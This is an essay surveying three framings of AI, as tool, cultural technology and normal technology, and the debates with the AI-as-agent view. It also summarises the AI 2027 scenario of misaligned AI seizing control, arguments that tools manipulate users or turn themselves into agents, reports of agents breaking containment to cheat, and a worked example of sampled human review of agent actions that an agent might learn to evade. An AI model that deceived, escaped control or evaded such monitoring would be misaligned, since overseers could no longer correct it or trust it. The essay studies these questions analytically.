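# AI as tool, cultural technology or normal technology: framings that reject the picture of AI as an agent

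## What the three framings say and what they oppose

One influential picture of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is of an agent with its own aims, a new kind of mind that may one day surpass its makers. Three framings reject that picture. They describe AI as a tool, as a cultural technology comparable to print or the library, and as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity.

Each of these is a framing, a description of AI that selects certain comparisons and so makes some questions and policies seem natural. Comparing AI to a new employee leads people to ask whether it is loyal, while comparing it to electricity leads them to ask who gets connected and who pays for the rewiring. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studied such framings through a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with 57 interviews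 with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It found ongoing disputes over how developers make AI, whether to speed up or slow down its development, and what an AI system is, with answers to the last ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". People used these framings for practical ends, such as deciding who should answer for AI's effects on society, but the findings don't show which framing is right.

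Most of the argument concerns large models, which are statistical models, such as large language models, that developers train on a vast body of human-made text, images or code. A language model first learns to predict how existing text continues, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without approval of each one. Developers usually make one by connecting a large model to software that lets it browse the web or run code, then running it in a loop in which it acts, checks the result and picks the next action. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, which is part of why people disagree about what it is.

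### The picture of AI as a separate species

Nobody in the debate denies that agents in this thin sense exist. The three framings oppose a stronger view, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe as treating AI like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, found an assumption underlying this view in studies of superintelligence, which typically cast AI as the mind of a rational agent that acts to maximise some measure of value. Theorists first developed that abstraction as an idealised model of human decision makers.

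The best-known worked example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In 2025 AI systems begin to work like employees, taking instructions over office chat and changing code on their own. By early 2027 they have nearly taken over programming, and China steals the leading model. OpenBrain uses AI to build better AI, which builds still better AI (recursive self-improvement), and this process reaches superintelligence in about a year. The systems also become misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people intended. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to continue at full speed, the AI systems build successors that share their own goals, come to run nearly everything,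 and in 2030 kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer method and the American systems turn out to be aligned, though the company had too little time to be sure.

When the scenario was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely date, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the team chose what it thought most likely on the large points, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the fictional AI ends up with.

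Early in 2026, the team checked the scenario against events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the evaluation group METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic was progressing to infer that AI was already speeding up AI development by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. They now expect an AI system that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The scenario is therefore still a live forecast, although the newer figure rests on outside estimates about one company, while the 65% covers many measures over 2025. The team also published the update in a hurry and warned of possible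 errors in the modelling.

The picture of AI as an agent is much older than large models. In the 1960s, a chatbot called ELIZA impressed users by imitating talk therapy with simple rules, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named the tendency to see a mind in such programs the "ELIZA effect". In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell traces *AI 2027* to I. J. Good, who foresaw an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Vinge added that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Engineers working on language models later borrowed the shoggoth, H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless servant that rebels against its masters. These literary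 origins don't show that the picture is wrong.

### Three replies, about three different things

None of the three framings began as an answer to *AI 2027*. The tool framing is more than a decade older, and the main statement of the cultural technology framing came out a few weeks before the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out two weeks after it, but they describe the timing as a coincidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

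The tool framing concerns how people build and use a system. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tool AI, which computes and displays answers or plans while a person decides and acts. The example in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than Karnofsky can and has no goal that it tries to maximise. It ranks and displays the routes, and the driver still steers the car. Drexler's report similarly recasts advanced AI as a broad set of services instead of a single mind. Karnofsky and Drexler both think that great ability does not require an agent.

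The cultural technology framing concerns where a model's abilities come from. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or libraries, changes how people pass on and find what other people know. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans place large models in this family because they let people draw on information that others have accumulated. They also compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, which are social technologies, or systematic ways of organising relations among people. They call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", but qualify this slightly by saying that people should not view the models *primarily* as agents. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social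 Technology* (2026) drops the qualification and says that anyone who regards such models as agents "in the making", with motives of their own, commits a "category error".

The normal technology framing concerns how society absorbs AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, hold that people should understand and govern AI as they did earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which find uses across the economy and prompt further inventions in many sectors. They count technologies with large effects as "normal", including electricity and the internet, and Narayanan compared AI with the industrial revolution in a keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The view rests on a causal model in which new capabilities affect society only through products, users and reorganised institutions, each of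 which can change only so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it affects society.

The framings are about different things, so someone can accept one and reject another. If a shopkeeper gives a large model a bank account and tells it to run the stockroom for a month, all its skills may come from things people once wrote down, as Farrell and colleagues would expect, but the shopkeeper is not using it as tool AI. If every AI system only displayed answers, as a map program does, firms might still adopt such systems within two years and radically change the labour market. That would be consistent with the tool framing but count against the normal technology framing. Agents might also take over software work while hospitals and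 courts spend thirty years reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about the pace, but "tool" would be a poor description of what was spreading.

The independence has limits, because a model that could only pass on what people already know would have trouble becoming superintelligent. Evidence for that strong version of the cultural framing is therefore also some evidence against *AI 2027*. The word "tool" can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, but they expect AI systems to do a good deal by themselves, not merely display answers. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of auditing and monitoring these systems.

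Their own case also has two parts. On the economy, they argue that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into real use along with the changes in habits, organisations and laws that this requires. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. They point out in their guide that the two arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other.

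### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay by saying that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Different evidence bears on each. A survey or experiment done today can refute the description. The prediction will take longer to test, because they expect economic and social transformation to take decades. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. Measurement alone can't settle the prescription, because it also depends on what people value and what else they could do.

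The other framings combine description, prediction and prescription in different proportions. Karnofsky's distinction matters most as advice to developers, and that advice could still hold even if every company turned out to sell agents. The *Science* article is mainly descriptive, though Farrell and Shalizi's phrase about agents "in the making" is partly predictive. *AI 2027* was published as an attempt at accurate prediction, with a disclaimer that the scenario was not a recommendation.

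This partly explains why the two sides talk past each other. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario, saying that radically different futures remain possible and that human and political choices help decide which one happens. Their refusal seems to follow from holding a view that is partly a prescription, rather than being a defect, as the *AI 2027* team considers it, though it does make the view harder to score for accuracy.

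One worry is that the view is hard to refute, because someone who holds all three parts at once can fall back on the prescription when the description fails, or on the description when the prediction fails. Narayanan and Kapoor add to this worry when they call their core thesis almost tautological to those who share it, and say that no breakthrough announced tomorrow should make anyone more sceptical of it. But they concede in their guide that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In his keynote, Narayanan defends the framework only "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs. So the thesis could turn out to be wrong, but a new model release or a disappointing product would not test it.

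Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they treat AI as a tool when they analyse its effects on society. They leave open whether an individual user does well to think of a particular system as a tool, an intern, a co-worker or a tutor. A programmer may get better results by briefing a coding agent like a new colleague, and doing so doesn't commit the programmer to any view about who controls AI in the long run or how soon the economy will change. *AI 2027* likens one of its fictional systems to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management, and a reader can find the comparison apt without believing either of the scenario's endings.

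### Agency, speed and governance

Adopting a framing commits a person to views on how far AI is an agent, how fast it will spread through society and change it, and what governments and companies should do.

People often confuse two questions about "agency": whether a particular system pursues goals, and whether AI as a whole determines its own future without human control. The tool framing is about the particular system, which need not pursue any goals. Farrell and colleagues deny that a large model is chiefly an agent, but it is unclear what they should say about an agent built from one. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with AI as a whole. They reject the idea that the technology determines its own future, but they can accept systems that act alone if people keep enough points of oversight. This position has a limit. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own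 work, Narayanan wrote that people will still do the work between tasks even if AI takes over every well-defined task, but that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break this balance.

*AI 2027* and the normal technology view disagree about how quickly AI will bring change. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after automated coding, and from 2028 robots that build more robots remake the physical economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. The tool framing has no timetable. Farrell, borrowing from Shalizi, sees AI as the latest stage of a slow "Singularity" that began with the Industrial Revolution. This view suggests upheaval and political struggle but gives no dates. Adoption figures therefore test the normal technology view directly but are barely relevant to the other two framings.

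Proposals for governance also differ. Someone who sees AI as a tool will want to influence what companies build. Farrell wants social scientists to work out how AI rearranges relations among people, and complains that Narayanan and Kapoor offer few specific arguments about the consequences they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it begins. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to prevent harm by limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had moved beyond prediction and were calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement.

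Some measures, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, make sense on either view, but the two views conflict on others. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly makes society more resilient if AI is normal, but could lead to a loss of control over a superintelligence if it is not. They still advise governments to promote open release cautiously and be ready to change course.

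## Tool AI: the proposal, the objections and its return as a design goal

### Score the options, then show them

The tool framing entered the debate in 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell considered whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. This small organisation thought someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. It therefore wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function in advance. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) recommended against donating. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching the machine on above 90%, even if the institute finished its theory and 100 well-qualified people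 checked it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course.

He also thought the institute had overlooked tool AI, which he considered safer. As he defined them, an agent and a tool both start by using a fixed set of data D to calculate which action A would do best on some measure P. In the Google Maps example, D is the road network and the traffic, P might be travel time, and A is a route. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that score well.

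Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no overarching "want", because neither of its steps is an instruction to make P as high as possible in the world. It can still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. Many programs can run as a tool or as an agent. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best guesses with a score beside each. He contrasted tools with the "oracle" of earlier discussions, a machine that does have goals and that people try to confine while it answers questions.

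Karnofsky wrote that a tool-AGI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since nearly all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. He added, with less confidence, that intelligence itself seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If programmers can find where the scoring ends in the code, they can leave out the instruction to act.

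He anticipated objections that the arrangement would break down. A tool could help improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them, and people could later stop requiring approval for kinds of request that had proved safe. He argued that anyone who launched an agent to get ahead of rivals in a race for power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down to install a Friendly utility function. Stopping such a person would take security measures. This answer implies that a safe tool does not stop people from wanting an agent, and much of the later argument was about how strongly they would want one.

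### Can a machine that only explains do harm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, thought the problem lay in the harmless-sounding instruction to show the user a plan. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that a planner better than any human expert will find plans whose merits people can't see. The true explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence to produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by thinking about it that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers would soon demand explanations that people can understand, but the program would then have to model the reader and choose among possible explanations by their effect on the reader's beliefs.

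Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction proves accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the program's explanations only on accuracy doesn't rule out this answer. Scoring them on how well things turn out doesn't solve the problem either, because a false explanation would then score higher than a true one whenever it led to a better outcome.

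Drexler later offered a way around the dilemma. Designers can have a system score each option by what would happen if the client took it, without counting how likely the client is to take it. If a map program ranks routes by driving time, making a slow road look attractive does not improve that road's ranking. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages. This concession seems to matter, given how ordinary chatbots are trained. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), current general-purpose systems are trained mainly to predict how a text continues and to give answers that human raters will like. Training on raters' preferences scores a system's explanations by their effect on readers, even when the system can only display text.

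Yudkowsky's point about checking is weaker in some fields than in others. Researchers can make a proposed protein and test what it does, and some mathematical answers are hard to find but easy to verify. A twenty-year business strategy can't be tested this way, so the user may have to choose between the tool's options on trust.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software by default advises rather than acts. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without the user's approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own. He suggested that people overestimate how much software merely advises because that is the kind they see. He accepted that a tool might prove to be the best design but denied that it was the obvious one, and he thought that building it safely would take much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

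### The plan to use the planner

The researcher Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan to double its sales. A good plan makes the best use of the company's resources, including the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, the tool's best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the AI, the better this plan becomes. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might have someone copy the software into an agent, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

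A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. The commenter still held that a tool asked for a million paperclips and then to stop should not propose a machine that never stops, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong claimed only that his argument works in a toy setting, and said that working out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

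The argument depends on which actions the tool can score, not on the tool wanting anything, as the title might suggest. A route planner scores only roads, so it never produces a plan in which it drives the car itself. A general planner that helps to run a company has no such limit, so its plans could include giving itself more control. A person would still have to accept that plan, and the argument seems least necessary here because people can think of giving the tool more control themselves. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". What happened is closer to this gradual change than to a tool scheming to gain control.

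### Why people might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence to explain why each small step from tool to agent seems like a good idea.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human checking takes a share h of the total time, making everything else faster can never make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the speed. As the AI gets better, a firm loses more by keeping the person involved, so it may do well to remove them even if the AI is worse in some other respect.

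Human involvement can also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players consult computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players let the machine propose moves and picked among them. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Overseers who rarely intervene lose the skill to do so. Customers also mostly want results. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would be happier not to drive at all. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but does not expect the pressure for it ever to go away.

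His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. Part of this argument is close to a proof. An agent can always choose to only communicate, and so act as a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and enough time to make up for what it loses while learning.

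The rest concerns learning, which is faster when the learner chooses what to look at. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. If the labelled points are placed at random, it needs roughly 1,000 of them. If it can choose each point, it can get the label of the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the answer and repeat, which takes about 10 labels. In general the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. Savings are rarely this large in real problems, but Gwern lists similar choices at every level of machine learning, including which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human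 games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained.

Gwern defines agency broadly. In his sense, a network that concentrates on certain words in a sentence is making a choice, even though it controls nothing outside the computation. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, but its owners could still have used the result to show good moves to a human player. Karnofsky's definition concerns only what happens after the scoring, so a developer could use most of the methods on Gwern's list and still sell a tool. Gwern's argument is stronger where a system has to act to get the knowledge it needs, as in his example of a robot arm. Random movements almost never produce a successful grip, so a system that learns only from a record of them has almost no successes to learn from.

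### Forklifts and services

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned how much of a modern system's ability comes from acting. Barak can't lift as much as a champion weightlifter, but with a forklift he can lift more. The useful strength belongs to the driver and machine together, and he proposed thinking of intelligence in the same way. Developers can't run trillions of training steps by having a model act in the world and waiting to see what happens, so most of the training has to consist of predicting text from a fixed collection. Barak estimated that this prediction made up 99.9% of the computation behind a system such as GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" on top that turned the predictor into a chatbot.

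That figure is for the models of 2023, and developers have since put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens what succeeds. The share of computation is also a poor guide to how a system behaves because, as Barak says, some extra training or even a well-chosen prompt can turn the predictor into an agent. He concluded that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that anyone can use, the future is more likely to contain many competing agents than a single dominant one. He did not claim that people would stay in charge of every action or that such a future would be safer.

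Drexler's case for services over a single mind, made four years earlier, supports the same conclusion. Translating a document and designing a spacecraft call for different abilities, and no single service requires them all. A general capacity to develop new services would therefore give people everything they wanted from an AGI, and engineers could test and compare the separate components and have them criticise one another. Some of the services would be agents, but they would be products of the system and would not drive its progress. Drexler saw no advantage in giving one AGI the single goal of curing cancer, because medical research already consists of many different jobs, from running experiments to allocating money, and the law requires human approval for several of them.

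He agreed with Gwern about speed, but only for decisions he called tactical, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. For strategic decisions, he argued, an AI that could decide well could also suggest excellent options, and leaders would have the time and the motive to make the choice themselves. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades of deliberation and still provides for an immediate response. Although one section of his report is headed "AGI agents offer no compelling value", he conceded that so many people want to build an AGI that someone would likely do so unless others actively prevented it.

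### How the predictions turned out

By 2023 readers of the forum LessWrong were debating whose predictions had been more accurate. In the thread *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with something like an early forecast of generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was holding up better because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. The evidence for that view has grown stronger in the three years since. The leading companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents that broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned work.

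Karnofsky's default picture fits the first widely used chatbots fairly well. They displayed text and had no explicit utility function of the kind the Singularity Institute had in mind. They also interpreted instructions with a good deal of common sense, which few people in the 2012 argument seem to have expected. But the tool stage didn't last. Large models are also harder to inspect than Karnofsky hoped, because they contain no readable table of actions and scores for the software to display.

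His idea that the scoring and the acting can be separated has held up better, but it also works against his argument. A model that writes a computer command produces the same text whether the surrounding software prints the command or runs it. Developers can therefore leave out the acting, as he said, but they or their customers can also add it back in an afternoon.

Gwern's economic prediction came true at least in software, where agents now do much of the work that chatbots used to advise on. His claim about intelligence is harder to judge because both sides can cite the same systems as evidence. Prediction from a fixed collection of text took models further than he seems to have expected, and he has said that GPT-3's ability to imitate agents made him take some of the risks of tools more seriously. Training by trial and error then added a great deal to what models could do. Yudkowsky was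 right that most software acts without first getting approval. Nobody needed persuading, so Armstrong's self-promoting tool was never tested.

Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. Much as he expected, AI now speeds up AI development through many systems and human teams, without a single program that rewrites itself. He was wrong to expect separate specialised systems, because one large model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also underrated the demand for general agents. It is still unclear whether leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves, as he predicted.

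### What it costs to check

The time people spend reviewing an AI's actions creates a pull towards agents that act without review. In a hypothetical task, an agent takes 400 actions and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one, so the review takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. If the agent itself works for 20 minutes, review accounts for 87% of the total time, and by Amdahl's law even an instantaneous agent would make the whole job only 15% faster.

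So the manager reviews a random 5% of the actions, or 20 actions, which takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. If one action in 200 is harmful, each task contains two harmful actions on average, and the sample includes an average of one every ten tasks. When a task contains exactly two, the reviewer misses both about 90% of the time, even if they recognise every harmful action they see.

The reviewer would catch more harmful actions if a filter chose the 20 actions better than chance. If those 20 included 90% of the harmful actions, the same reviewer would catch an average of 1.8 of the two in the same 6 minutes 40 seconds. The manager would get most of the safety of full review in a twentieth of the time, provided that the filter doesn't misreport what it finds and the agent can't learn to evade it.

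### Tools on purpose

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern machine learning, and his colleagues intend the "Scientist AI" to do this job, among others. Bengio no longer expects tools to be the default. He and his colleagues want people to build them deliberately, and they see the degree of agency as the difference between a "dangerous competitor" and a "useful tool". They divide agency into three parts: goals, intelligence and "affordances", the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. Karnofsky's tool has none beyond the screen. The Scientist AI is meant to lack goals as well, so that it stays safe when people or other machines act on its answers.

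The Scientist AI design combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen. Both account for their own uncertainty. Today's models are trained to imitate people and to please them, and Bengio and colleagues fear that they acquire human motives and learn to deceive in the process. The Scientist AI would instead be trained to explain what people write and do. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and a prediction's effects on the world would not count towards its score.

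Forecasts can still change what they forecast, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient. The proposed remedy is to ask the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. It would estimate how long the patient would live if nobody heard the estimate, and its prediction about an election would leave out the prediction's own influence on voters.

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses: helping scientists, assisting research into safe superintelligence, and screening the actions of agents that other people build anyway. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the screening would work. Before an agent can carry out a proposed action, such as installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and the uncertainty of those estimates. The surrounding software then compares the results with limits people have set in advance.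 Other, partly independent checks back up the predictor in case it is wrong.

The case for the design is still mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper contains no equations, and its guarantee holds only in the limit, as computing power grows and training approaches the correct probabilities. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a system can honestly predict agents and their actions without choosing its outputs to achieve anything. The argument covers only goals that might arise inside the predictor, and does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent.

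Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A user can ask it what to do to achieve some goal, follow the answer, report the result and ask again. If this loop is automated, the whole system is an agent. Karnofsky's tool has the same weakness, and no choice of training method removes it, because the loop is outside the model. Bengio and colleagues therefore want security measures and laws as well.

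Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 start with the prohibition. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run models, at a level meant to keep AGI and superintelligence out of reach, and to impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties. His proposal would still allow powerful tools that lack at least one of them.

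Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face use autonomy alone to decide which AI systems should not be built. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a program whose output has no influence on what happens next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs its own code without constraints set by people. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and ask developers not to build the highest. They would accept less autonomous agents over which people keep some control.

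Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* reported on in September 2026, permits agents but restricts their conduct. A model would have to let people shut it down and give up on a task if finishing it meant getting around the rules. Microsoft has not yet trained a model on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

These proposals differ widely in how they would treat the agent with 400 actions. Microsoft's draft would allow it as long as it stopped when told. Mitchell and colleagues would allow it within limits people had set, but not if it could write new abilities for itself and use them unchecked. Aguirre would decide based on how general and capable the underlying model was, and Bengio and colleagues would want a predictor to vet its actions. Unlike a strict reading of Karnofsky's tool, none of them requires a person to approve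 all 400 actions.

### Whether competition lets the limits hold

A company that adopts a limit on its own loses speed or customers, and its rivals don't. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars today, vastly more than LawZero's $40 million. They see global coordination as the only way out of such a race, but hope that agreement will come more easily if a safe system can supply many of the same benefits. BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Bengio was calling for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Three weeks later, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio addressed researchers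 whose training or work had drawn on his own.

Limits on an AI differ greatly in how much they hinder its work and how likely they are to last. A duty to accept shutdown hardly affects the work on a day when nobody presses the button, so Microsoft could plausibly keep to it even if its competitors did not. A duty to abandon a task rather than break a rule leaves some work unfinished, and a customer in a hurry may go to a less scrupulous supplier. Screening by a predictor falls in between, depending on how long each check takes and how often it blocks something harmless. Full human review takes more than two hours per task in the illustration, so it would survive only where the law required it or a single mistake would be ruinous.

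Aguirre's caps are the most exposed to competition, because they are meant to stop the systems that companies and governments most want. They would need enforcement across borders. Gwern says only that the pressure towards agents will always be there, though his argument is sometimes read as proof that no such limit can last. Medicine and aviation have kept many of their checks despite decades of commercial pressure to cut them, mainly because every competitor has to follow the same rules. Karnofsky's remark about the programmer who races ahead also supports enforced limits. He expected that person to ignore any theory of safe design, and thought the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

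## Large models as cultural and social technologies

Alison Gopnik, the psychologist behind the cultural technology framing, wrote in a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories" for understanding large models (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). She compared asking whether a language model is intelligent, or knows about the world, to asking the same of the University of California's library. People on both sides of the argument over tool AI, by contrast, assumed that a very capable system would either be an agent or could easily become one.

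### The library comparison

Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) similarly describes large models as a new form of information retrieval, about as likely as a library card catalogue to become uncontrollable minds. Farrell and colleagues also use the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy that keeps the broad picture and loses detail.

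In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test and outperform a very good lawyer on a typical query. Gopnik replied by asking who knows more, Cowen or the Berkeley library. A written legal code contains more law than any lawyer can remember, but nobody thinks the code is a lawyer. Easy access to the code makes lawyers better at their work, and she expects better access to other people's knowledge to be "transformative" in the same way.

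Comparing large models to print or libraries does not belittle them. Gopnik told Cowen that a kitten is an intelligent agent, but one more kitten probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. The comparison does imply that a model doesn't know things, just as a library doesn't know which of its books are true. Gopnik explains models' invented facts in a similar way, saying that developers train a model to produce what people will like, while even a baby is trying to find out what is true. Cowen answered that such errors were becoming much rarer. That matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't settle whether models know things, because a better reference work also contains fewer mistakes.

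People can have a dialogue with a language model but not with a shelf of books, as a Templeton Foundation article on Gopnik's work points out. A model also constantly writes new sentences, including some about court cases that never happened, whereas a library holds only books that someone wrote.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to defend the comparison against this last difference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the page was copied by accident, because the copy gets its meaning from the original through a chain of causes. They call this derivative meaning, and reserve "basic" meaning for the words of beings that have beliefs, desires and intentions. If a large model is only a cultural technology, everything it writes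 must have derivative meaning or none.

New sentences can pass this test. A program that draws words at random from a pile of books might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by a fluke, but Lederman and Mahowald think the result would have no more meaning as a sentence than letters the wind has blown into sand. A program that takes the same sentence from a biography and swaps in another name might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful. Both its words and its structure come from human writers. Lederman and Mahowald argue that large models do something similar on a much larger scale, since they produce meaningful text when trained on meaningful text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, even a court case that a model invents gets its meaning from human writing. This defence covers only what the words mean. It leaves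 open whether a model can discover a truth that no one had found, which experiments would have to test.

### Why Farrell and colleagues reject talk of agents

The *Science* article extends Gopnik's comparison with libraries to institutions. Farrell and colleagues argue that humans have always relied on culture to learn from one another, and have also needed ways to coordinate what many people know and want. A price lets a buyer respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. An election turns millions of opinions into one decision, and a government's categories let officials deal with people they will never meet. Each mechanism produces a summary that leaves out most of the detail, and people act on that summary.

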